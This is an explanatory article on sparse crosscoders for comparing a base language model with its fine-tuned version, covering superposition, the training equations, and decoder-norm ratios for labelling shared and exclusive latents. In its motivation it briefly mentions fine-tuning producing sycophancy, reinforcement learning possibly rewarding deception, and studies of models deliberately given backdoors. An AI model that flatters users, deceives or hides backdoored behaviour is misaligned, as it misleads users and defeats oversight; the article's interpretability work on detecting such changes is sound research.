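# Crosscoders for comparing a base and a fine-tuned language model, and the decoder-norm test for shared and exclusive latents

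## Sparse dictionaries and the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training on a very large amount of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text comes in. Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and takes turns in a conversation. *Model diffing* is the study of how a fine-tuned model differs internally from its base model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced a tool for this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. The tool, called a *crosscoder*, is a single dictionary of concepts that a researcher fits to the internal states of both models at once. It extends the *sparse autoencoder*, which is a dictionary fitted to one model, and inherits some of its faults.

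### Concepts as directions

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector, the *residual stream*, for each token. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. The vector's values at a given layer are the model's *activations* for that token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries, so a token's activations at layer 13, for example, are a point in a 2,304-dimensional space.

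Single entries of that vector have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if we multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, the model behaves identically but the entries are completely different. Any readable parts of the vector are more likely to be directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept, or *feature*, as a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

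A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more than 2,304 concepts. But the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with $n$. *Superposition* is the use of such directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. The features then interfere, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of many others. If features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, active features rarely interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint activations.

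Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network. They trained it to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and to recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. With dense features, the network gave each of the two most important features its own axis and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Later theory has quantified the role of sparsity. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that must recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active.

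Cammarata disputes that real networks work this way in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay revisits the image-model neurons that first suggested superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to describe. Cammarata attributes their apparently jumbled meanings to architectural problems and weak tools, and proposes studying neurons, the units inside a layer, directly. But the residual stream, where crosscoder researchers usually work, has no neurons of its own, so they still need a way to find the directions.

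### The sparse autoencoder

The difficulty is that a researcher has a large pile of activation vectors and knows neither the directions nor which of them are present in any one vector. A sparse autoencoder estimates both together. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the form that matters most for crosscoders. For an activation vector $x$, an encoder computes one non-negative number per dictionary element, and a decoder adds the elements up again:

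$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each element $i$ is a *latent*. Its activation value is $f_i(x)$, and its *decoder vector* $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. Many papers use "feature" for both the latent and the concept in the model, but separate words are helpful because a latent may not match any concept. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in $x$, but only a few fire on a given token. For example, in an autoencoder for the chat model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments.

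Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|_2$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy. The penalty includes the decoder norm $\|d_i\|_2$ because, without it, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

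The L1 penalty makes a latent's activations too small, which becomes important once there are two models. Suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 and the true strength of its concept on some token is $a$. Minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ over activations $f \ge 0$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this bias in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so training mainly minimises reconstruction error.

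Researchers describe a trained dictionary with a few standard measures. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. The *fraction of variance explained* compares the reconstruction with always guessing the average activation, so 0 means no improvement on that guess and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. A *dead latent* is one that never fires over a long sample, typically ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance, but the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 35% to 65% as the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and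 adding a loss term that makes dead latents model the remaining error.

Good scores on these measures don't guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but nobody would learn anything from it. The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also matter a great deal to the model's predictions. When they ran GPT-4 on their autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

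By late 2026 sparse dictionaries were still in use but were no longer the field's main focus. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved from decomposing whole models into interpretable components towards nearer-term safety work. Newer tools, such as the natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translate activations directly into text.

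### Why look only at what fine-tuning changed

A dictionary with millions of latents takes a long time to read, and most of the latents represent things like bridges and percent signs that a safety auditor has no reason to inspect. Programmers have a similar problem with large code bases, so they review the *diff*, the list of lines that changed since the last approved version. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of doing this with neural networks to the Clarity team at OpenAI in 2018. If an earlier model has already passed review, a reviewer could concentrate on how its successor differs.

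Researchers were comparing networks well before that, but mostly with measures that summarise how similar two whole representations are. A similarity score can show that fine-tuning changed a layer slightly, but not whether the model learned to refuse requests or to flatter the user.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give two reasons for studying what fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than the entire model. It also causes much troublesome behaviour, such as sycophancy, and they worry that reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward deception.

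This approach depends on fine-tuning leaving most of the model unchanged, and there is decent evidence that it does. Lindsey and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuned models relied on much the same mechanisms as their base models, or in which fine-tuning only masked abilities that were easy to restore. They also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on base models largely still worked on the fine-tuned versions. More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors and other hidden behaviours. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had from pre-training.

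None of this rules out new concepts, because a base-model dictionary could reconstruct a chat model's activations very well on average and still miss a few concepts that fire on one token in a hundred thousand. Before the neuron study, Minder and colleagues considered the case for reuse suggestive but unproven.

If fine-tuning mostly reuses the base model's features, few latents will be exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and even a small error rate can make the diff unreliable. Suppose 100 latents in a dictionary of 10,000 truly belong to the fine-tuned model alone. A test that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 will add 99 false positives, so about half of the latents it flags will be mistakes.

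### Why two separate dictionaries do not line up

Two sparse autoencoders can learn different latents even when they are trained on the same model. This makes it unreliable to compare two models by training an autoencoder on each and looking for latents in one dictionary that are missing from the other.

Part of the trouble is trivial. Latents come in no particular order, so latent 512 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 512 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, handle this with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors lead to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors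 that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

They then trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. The two shared just 42% of their 32,768 latents. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a researcher can't simply discard them as noise.

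These numbers serve as a control for model diffing, because two training runs on the same model produce dictionaries that differ in more than half of their latents. So if a researcher trains one dictionary on a base model and another on its chat version, a latent in the second that has no partner in the first is almost no evidence about what fine-tuning changed.

Overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, and it was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies, with smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2, had found more than 90% of latents in common. Much of the disagreement may also be harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find that the latents which recur across seeds account for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance, while the unstable ones have little effect individually and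 respond mainly to rare surface patterns in the text. Using synthetic data with a known structure, they show that different runs can find the same low-dimensional subspace but represent it with different directions, much as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. These results are more reassuring for reconstruction than for finding a rare behaviour that fine-tuning added, because the latent for that behaviour may well be among the unstable ones.

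Some methods avoid the matching problem. Neurons keep their positions through fine-tuning, so Shone and Dunlap could compare them one by one. A researcher can also run a base-model autoencoder on both models and see which latents fire more in one than in the other. Lindsey and colleagues consider this diff useful because it shows the fine-tuned model using old concepts in new places. However, it can only describe changes using latents already in the base model's dictionary. Another option is to train an autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations.

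The crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. Each latent has one activation value, computed from both models together, and two decoder vectors, one for each model. The design therefore pairs the vectors automatically, and a concept can have a different direction in each model as long as the same firing pattern fits both. A different seed could still give a different dictionary, but within a single run the same latents have to reconstruct both models' activations, so a researcher can measure how much each latent contributes to each model's reconstruction.

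## How a crosscoder encodes and reconstructs two models with one set of latents

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, record the activations of both at one layer, and adjust only the crosscoder's weights. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each model, or four vectors in total. Minder and colleagues, for example, trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. At 2,304 entries per vector, that comes to about 680 million weights, roughly a quarter of the number in Gemma 2 2B.

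### One training step

Each training example comes from one token in a text, such as "cheese" in "How do I make cheese?". A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so "cheese" has the same position in both models. At the chosen layer, the residual stream at that position is a vector $x^{\mathrm{base}}$ in the base model and a vector $x^{\mathrm{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned model. This pair of vectors is the training example.

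Tokens from the same passage give similar activation pairs, so researchers shuffle the pairs before training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, collected activations from sequences of 1,024 tokens, shuffled them in a buffer and trained on 4,096 pairs per step. They left out the beginning-of-sequence token because its activations are often abnormally large.

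The crosscoder first computes one activation value for each latent $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\mathrm{base}} \cdot x^{\mathrm{base}} + w_i^{\mathrm{ft}} \cdot x^{\mathrm{ft}} + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

Each dot product measures how well one model's activation matches the latent's encoder vector for that model. The crosscoder adds the two dot products and a bias, then applies the ReLU. The result is a single number that does not show how much each model contributed.

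Two decoders then use the same activation values to rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat{x}^{\mathrm{base}} = b^{\mathrm{dec,base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\mathrm{ft}} = b^{\mathrm{dec,ft}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}$$

The loss for an L1 crosscoder, which is the original kind, adds both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2^2 + \|x^{\mathrm{ft}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{ft}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\|_2\right)$$

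Training averages this over the batch and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a latent's base decoder vector, the slope of the loss on one token is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i^{\mathrm{base}}} = -2 f_i \left(x^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{base}}\right) + \lambda f_i\, \frac{d_i^{\mathrm{base}}}{\|d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2}$$

Training moves the vector against this slope, so the error term moves it towards the part of the base activation still missing from the reconstruction, and the penalty term shortens it. Both terms contain $f_i$, so a decoder vector changes only on tokens where its latent fires. The fine-tuned model's error doesn't appear in the formula, but it does affect the base encoder vector, because that vector helps to set $f_i$, which goes into both reconstructions.

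*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) average the two encoder outputs instead of adding them. This doesn't change what a crosscoder can represent, because doubling the encoder weights cancels the factor of one half. With the same initial weights, however, averaging halves the activations at the start of training.

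Minder and colleagues write the reconstruction error as the average of two unsquared lengths, whereas Lindsey and colleagues add two squared ones. Partly for this reason, values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not comparable. For the same pair of Gemma 2 2B models, Minder and colleagues used about 0.04 and Kissane and colleagues used 2. The scale of the activations also matters. Halving every activation divides the squared error by four but the penalty only by two, so the same $\lambda$ then enforces sparsity more strongly.

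### What the single activation value implies

Because the models share $f_i$, a latent can't be active for one model and inactive for the other on the same token. If both of its decoder vectors are non-zero, it contributes to both reconstructions whenever it is active, always in the same proportion. If fine-tuning keeps a concept's direction the same but makes the model use the concept in new situations, one latent can't represent the change. The crosscoder needs more latents for the situations where only one model uses the concept.

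As in a sparse autoencoder, only the product of a latent's activation and its decoder vector matters, so decoder lengths have no fixed scale. Researchers therefore label latents by a ratio of the two models' decoder lengths. A base decoder vector of length 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself, but if it is one tenth as long as its fine-tuned counterpart, the latent contributes much less to the base model's reconstruction than to the fine-tuned model's.

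A latent's decoder norm for a model shows how much the latent contributes to that model's reconstruction. It doesn't show which model's activations made the latent fire, since that depends on the encoders. *fmxcoders* finds that in crosscoders trained on several layers of one model, decoder norms are spread evenly across the layers, yet only one or two layers on average effectively drive each latent's activation. The equations allow the same mismatch in a crosscoder trained on two models.

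### An example with two latents

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, that all biases are zero, and that on some token the base activation is $(3, 4)$ and the fine-tuned activation is $(3, 8)$. The crosscoder has two latents:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base encoder vector | $(1/6,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ -1/2)$ |
| Fine-tuned encoder vector | $(1/6,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1/2)$ |
| Activation | $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$ | $-2 + 4 = 2$ |
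| Base decoder vector | $(3, 4)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Fine-tuned decoder vector | $(3, 4)$ | $(0, 2)$ |

The base reconstruction is $1 \times (3,4) + 2 \times (0,0) = (3,4)$. The fine-tuned reconstruction is $1 \times (3,4) + 2 \times (0,2) = (3,8)$. Both are exact, so the loss consists only of the penalty. Latent 1 has a decoder norm of 5 in each model and contributes $1 \times (5 + 5) = 10$. Latent 2 contributes $2 \times (0 + 2) = 4$. These sum to 14, so the loss is $14\lambda$.

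Latent 1 has equal decoder norms, so it would count as shared, and latent 2 would count as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. But latent 2 still depends on the base model's activation, because its encoder vectors subtract the base model's second coordinate from the fine-tuned model's. It fires when that coordinate is larger in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the base activation with zeros would raise latent 2's activation from 2 to 4.

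### Why the penalty adds the two norms

A crosscoder is almost the same thing as an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on longer vectors. Minder and colleagues show this by placing the two activations end to end, and doing the same with each latent's encoder and decoder vectors:

$$x = \left[x^{\mathrm{base}},\, x^{\mathrm{ft}}\right], \qquad w_i = \left[w_i^{\mathrm{base}},\, w_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\right], \qquad d_i = \left[d_i^{\mathrm{base}},\, d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\right]$$

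The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ equals the sum of the two separate dot products, so the activations are the same. The squared error of the long vector equals the sum of the two squared errors. Only the penalty differs, because an ordinary autoencoder would multiply each activation by the length of the whole stacked decoder vector, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared norms. In the example, latent 1 would contribute $\sqrt{25 + 25} \approx 7.07$ instead of 10 and latent 2 would still contribute 4, so the total penalty would be about 11.07 instead of 14.

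This looks like a detail, but it largely determines whether a decoder vector can shrink all the way to zero. Consider a latent whose decoder norms are $a$ in the fine-tuned model and $b$ in the base model, and see how strongly each penalty pulls $b$ downwards:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}(a + b) = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

The full pull is these values times $\lambda f_i$. Under the sum, the pull on $b$ is the same for any positive $b$, but under the stacked norm it weakens as $b$ shrinks. With $a$ fixed at 5, the stacked norm's pull falls from 0.71 at $b = 5$ to 0.20 at $b = 1$ and 0.02 at $b = 0.1$, so the penalty barely shortens a base decoder vector that is already short.

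The fading matters because a crosscoder rarely reconstructs activations exactly, so there is nearly always a small error in the base reconstruction that a latent could help to reduce, if only by chance. Suppose the base activation in the example had been $(3, 4.2)$, the latents fired as before, and $\lambda = 1$. Latent 1 would leave 0.2 of the second coordinate unexplained. Latent 2 could reduce this error if its base decoder vector were $(0, b)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, which would make the base error $(0.2 - 2b)^2$.

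Starting from $b = 0$, lengthening the vector reduces the error by 0.8 per unit of length. The sum penalty rises by 2 per unit, so the vector stays at exactly zero. The stacked penalty, $2\sqrt{4 + b^2}$, is flat at $b = 0$, so a small increase in length barely raises it, and the best value is about $b = 0.09$.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold for the sum penalty. Let $r$ be the leftover base activation along the direction in which the base decoder vector would point, averaged over the tokens where the latent fires, with more weight on tokens where it fires strongly. The sum penalty keeps the base decoder vector at zero as long as $r$ is below $\lambda/2$. Under the stacked norm, any positive $r$, however small, gives a non-zero base decoder vector while $a$ is above zero. The threshold is useful if the leftover is noise, but it removes real information if the leftover is a faint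 trace of the concept in the base model.

Stacking also lowers the penalty on shared latents. If a latent has a decoder norm of 5 in one model, giving it a vector of the same length in the other model adds 5 per unit of activation under the sum penalty, but only 2.07 under the stacked norm. Training with the stacked norm therefore favors merging concepts across models, even when they don't quite match.

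Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum, which they describe as the L1 norm of the per-layer norms, to find latents specific to one layer or model and to compare a crosscoder's loss with that of separate autoencoders. A smaller penalty for latents spread over several sets of activations would spoil that comparison, because a stacked crosscoder would reach a lower loss simply by spreading its latents. The sum avoids this by counting the decoder norm for each set in full.

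Lindsey and colleagues note that the stacked norm gives a better trade-off than the sum between reconstruction error and the number of latents active overall, and that it may be preferable when a researcher needs neither the comparison nor the specific latents. They used the sum in all their experiments.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), a later informal note from the same team at Anthropic, says outright that computing one norm over both models does not produce exclusive latents, while summing separate norms encourages them. The note gives no measurements, but the claim fits the derivation. It also means that the number of exclusive latents in an L1 crosscoder depends on the form of the penalty as well as on the two models, so the count doesn't directly measure how much fine-tuning changed.

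The choice between summed and stacked decoder norms seems to matter less when a crosscoder has no sparsity penalty. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and uses the decoder norms only to rank them. When Minder and colleagues ranked by the stacked norm instead of the sum, they did not find more latents that were truly specific to the chat model.

### From layers to models

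Lindsey and colleagues originally designed the crosscoder for comparing layers. A transformer often carries a feature through many layers of its residual stream, and separate autoencoders trained on each layer would each learn their own copy of it. A crosscoder that reads from and writes to every layer can represent the feature once. The equations are the same, except that the sums run over layers instead of models.

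In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, though at large budgets it needed about twice the computation to match the autoencoders' loss. Many latents kept substantial decoder norms over most of the layers while their decoder directions changed across those layers. A method that required a feature to keep one direction would have had trouble recognising these as the same feature.

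The sums can also run over checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025). *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 checkpoints of the Pythia models and treated a feature's decoder norm at each checkpoint as a measure of how strongly the feature was present. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000.

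### Training in practice

Minder and colleagues give each latent the same random encoder vector for both models, then set its decoder vectors equal to its encoder vectors. Each latent therefore starts with identical decoder vectors for the two models, and any later difference in their lengths comes from training.

They found the initial length of these vectors crucial for the crosscoder to converge. For Gemma 2 2B, they set the length to 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK crosscoder, and they recommend tuning it for each new setting. Kissane and colleagues give a similar warning based on crosscoders trained across layers.

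A rough calculation suggests why the two values are so far apart. With random initial vectors and similar activations in the two models, about half the latents in an L1 crosscoder fire on any given token. Their contributions add up to roughly the true activation times the expansion factor (here 32, the number of latents divided by the activation dimension) times the square of the initial norm. An initial norm of 1.0 would therefore make the first reconstructions about 32 times too large, while 0.05 makes them about 8% of the right size. A BatchTopK crosscoder with about 100 active latents per token sums far fewer contributions, so it can start with much longer vectors.

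Published settings vary a good deal:

| Crosscoder | Sparsity method | Latents | Initial decoder norm | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | L1 | 16,384 | 0.08 | 400 million tokens |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | L1 | 16,384 | 0.08 | about 400 million tokens |
| Minder and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 73,728 | 0.05 | 100 million tokens each of web and chat text |
| Minder and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 73,728 | 1.0 | 100 million tokens each of web and chat text |
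| Jiralerspong and Bricken | BatchTopK | 131,072 | 0.4 | 100 million pairs of activations |

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller crosscoder with an expansion factor of 8 and an initial norm of 0.1. Kassem and colleagues trained a crosscoder with an expansion factor of 5 on about 200 million tokens.

Several researchers also introduce sparsity gradually. *Crosscoding Through Time* raises the L1 coefficient to its full value over the first 5% of training. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues started their BatchTopK crosscoder at 1,000 latents per token and reduced this to 200 over 5,000 steps, which they recommend to prevent dead latents. They also lowered the initial norm to 0.3. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the same sparsity schedule so that latents could form before the limit took full effect.

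If one model's activations are much larger than the other's, its errors dominate the loss. This problem was severe for Jiralerspong and Bricken because they compared models from different families, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They rescaled the activations so that both models contributed about equally, and they excluded any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Some of Qwen's activations were up to ten times the median, especially on the first token.

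Their comparisons also show that the two models can have different activation sizes and tokenizers. One pair had activations of 4,096 and 2,880 dimensions, which a crosscoder can handle because each model has its own encoder and decoder. The tokenizers also differed, so they matched stretches of text and used the activation at the last token of each stretch. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same activation size and tokenizer.

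Researchers then check the result with the usual measures for sparse autoencoders. After one pass through the data, the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues explained 84.6% of the variance on held-out text with an L0 of about 112, and 7.8% of its latents were dead. Kissane and colleagues' smaller crosscoder explained about 78% with an L0 of 81. Checking both models separately is useful because a good total could hide a poor reconstruction of one of them. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* accepts a configuration only if it explains more than 75% of the variance with an L0 of at most 250 in both the base and the fine-tuned model.

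A small research group can get enough compute to do all this, at least with small models. For a pair the size of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues needed about 8 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, to collect each model's activations, and about 10 hours on an older A100 to train each crosscoder. They estimate that reproducing all the experiments in their paper would take about 180 H100 hours, including tests of the finished crosscoders but not the trial runs they left out of the paper. Llama 3.1 8B needed 150% to 200% more compute. Jiralerspong and Bricken, whose models were mostly that size, spent about a day on three H100s collecting activations for each pair and another day on one H100 training each crosscoder.

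Although the two models share latents, a crosscoder takes as much computation to train as two separate autoencoders that each have as many latents as the crosscoder, by the count Lindsey and colleagues give for layers.

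## The decoder-norm ratio and the three groups of latents

Researchers label a crosscoder's latents after training by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. They call a latent shared if the lengths are similar, and exclusive to one model if that model's vector is much longer.

Researchers have chosen quite different thresholds for what counts as "much longer". They also use two formulas for the comparison, and because both run from 0 to 1, the same number can mean different things in different papers.

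### Two formulas for the same comparison

Let $a$ be the length of a latent's fine-tuned decoder vector and $b$ the length of its base decoder vector. Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger length and rescale the result:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{a - b}{\max(a, b)}\right)$$

Others, including Jiralerspong and Bricken, divide one length by the sum of both:

$$R = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

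Both formulas give 0 if the fine-tuned vector has zero length, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base vector has zero length. They depend only on the quotient of the two lengths, so it doesn't matter that decoder lengths have no fixed scale. They also rank the latents in the same order, so either can be used to find the most extreme ones. In an L1 crosscoder, the penalty on a latent is its activation times $a + b$, so $R$ is also the share of that penalty that comes from the fine-tuned decoder vector.

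To convert between them, suppose the base vector is the shorter one and $b = ra$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{r}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{1 + r} = \frac{1}{3 - 2\Delta}$$

If the fine-tuned vector is the shorter one, each value becomes one minus the value given here.

| Base norm as a share of fine-tuned norm | $\Delta$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.556 |
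| 60% | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| 43% | 0.786 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.833 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.909 |
| 5.3% | 0.974 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The two values never differ by more than 0.09, but small differences matter near the ends of the scale. A latent with $\Delta = 0.95$ has a base vector a tenth as long as its fine-tuned vector, while a latent with $R = 0.95$ has a base vector only about a nineteenth as long.

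Inconsistencies in the literature make the mix-up even easier. Minder et al. and Kassem et al. both credit their formula to Lindsey et al., but one paper uses $\Delta$ and the other uses $R$. Kassem et al. also put the base norm in the numerator, so 1 means base only. However, they look for the effects of fine-tuning at the right-hand end of the histogram, which is the base end by their own formula, so they presumably plotted the ratio the other way round.

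### Where researchers draw the lines

Most published cut-offs come from comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version. An exception is *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, in which Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained separately from scratch. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token.

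To make the cut-offs comparable, the last column of the table gives the length of the shorter decoder vector in an exclusive latent as a percentage of the longer one.

| Source | Formula | Shared | Exclusive | Shorter vector in an exclusive latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | $R$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | Outer clusters, no stated cut-off | Not fixed |
| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1 | Up to 20% |
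| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | $R$ | Around 0.5 | Below 0.05 and above 0.95 | Up to 5.3% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | $\Delta$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 | Up to 60% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | $R$ | Not fixed | The 500 lowest and 500 highest | About 20% and 13% at the mean ratios |
| Kassem and colleagues | $R$ | Not fixed | The 3 most extreme | Not fixed |

Suppose a latent's base decoder vector is half as long as its fine-tuned one. Then $\Delta$ is 0.75 and $R$ is 0.67. Chaudhari and colleagues would call this latent exclusive, Kissane and colleagues would call it shared, and Minder and colleagues would give it no label. If the base vector were a tenth as long as the fine-tuned one, Minder and colleagues would call the latent fine-tuned-only, but it would still miss the cut-off used by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

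The cut-offs of Minder and colleagues leave two gaps, from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9, and many latents fall into them. Subtracting the labelled latents from the total of 73,728 gives the last row here:

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| None | 15,546 | 11,216 |

In the L1 crosscoder, 21% of the latents have no label, compared with 15% in the BatchTopK crosscoder, although some of these may be dead. The L1 crosscoder has almost five times as many unlabelled latents as chat-only ones. Unlabelled latents deserve more attention than they get, because if fine-tuning made a model represent an existing concept twice as strongly, the latent for that concept would probably have no label.

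A stricter cut-off would greatly change the comparison between the two crosscoders. With a cut-off of 0.95 on $R$, the BatchTopK crosscoder would have no chat-only latents. Its most extreme one, which fires when a user's message contains false information, has a $\Delta$ of 0.953, which corresponds to an $R$ of only 0.914. In the L1 crosscoder, a latent with a $\Delta$ of 0.964 ranks only 1,963rd by $\Delta$. We would expect this difference if the summed penalty, which a BatchTopK crosscoder lacks, pushes short decoder vectors to zero.

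Jiralerspong and Bricken, who used BatchTopK, report that a standard crosscoder almost never has a decoder norm of exactly zero. They therefore took the 500 latents with the most extreme ratios for each model. Ranking avoids a cut-off, but it always selects 500 latents per model, however similar the models are. The ratios should therefore be reported along with the ranks, since even the most extreme ratios are close to 0.5 when the two models are identical.

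*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* fits a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell curves) to the ratios from each training run and uses the fit to set that run's cut-offs. This works even if the clusters move from one run to the next, but two latents with the same ratio can get different labels in different runs, which makes it hard to compare counts between runs.

### The first results

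Lindsey and colleagues made the first model diff of this kind with a 1-million-latent crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They wanted to know whether the latents would separate into shared and exclusive ones, and expected exclusive latents to represent concepts the model learned or forgot during fine-tuning.

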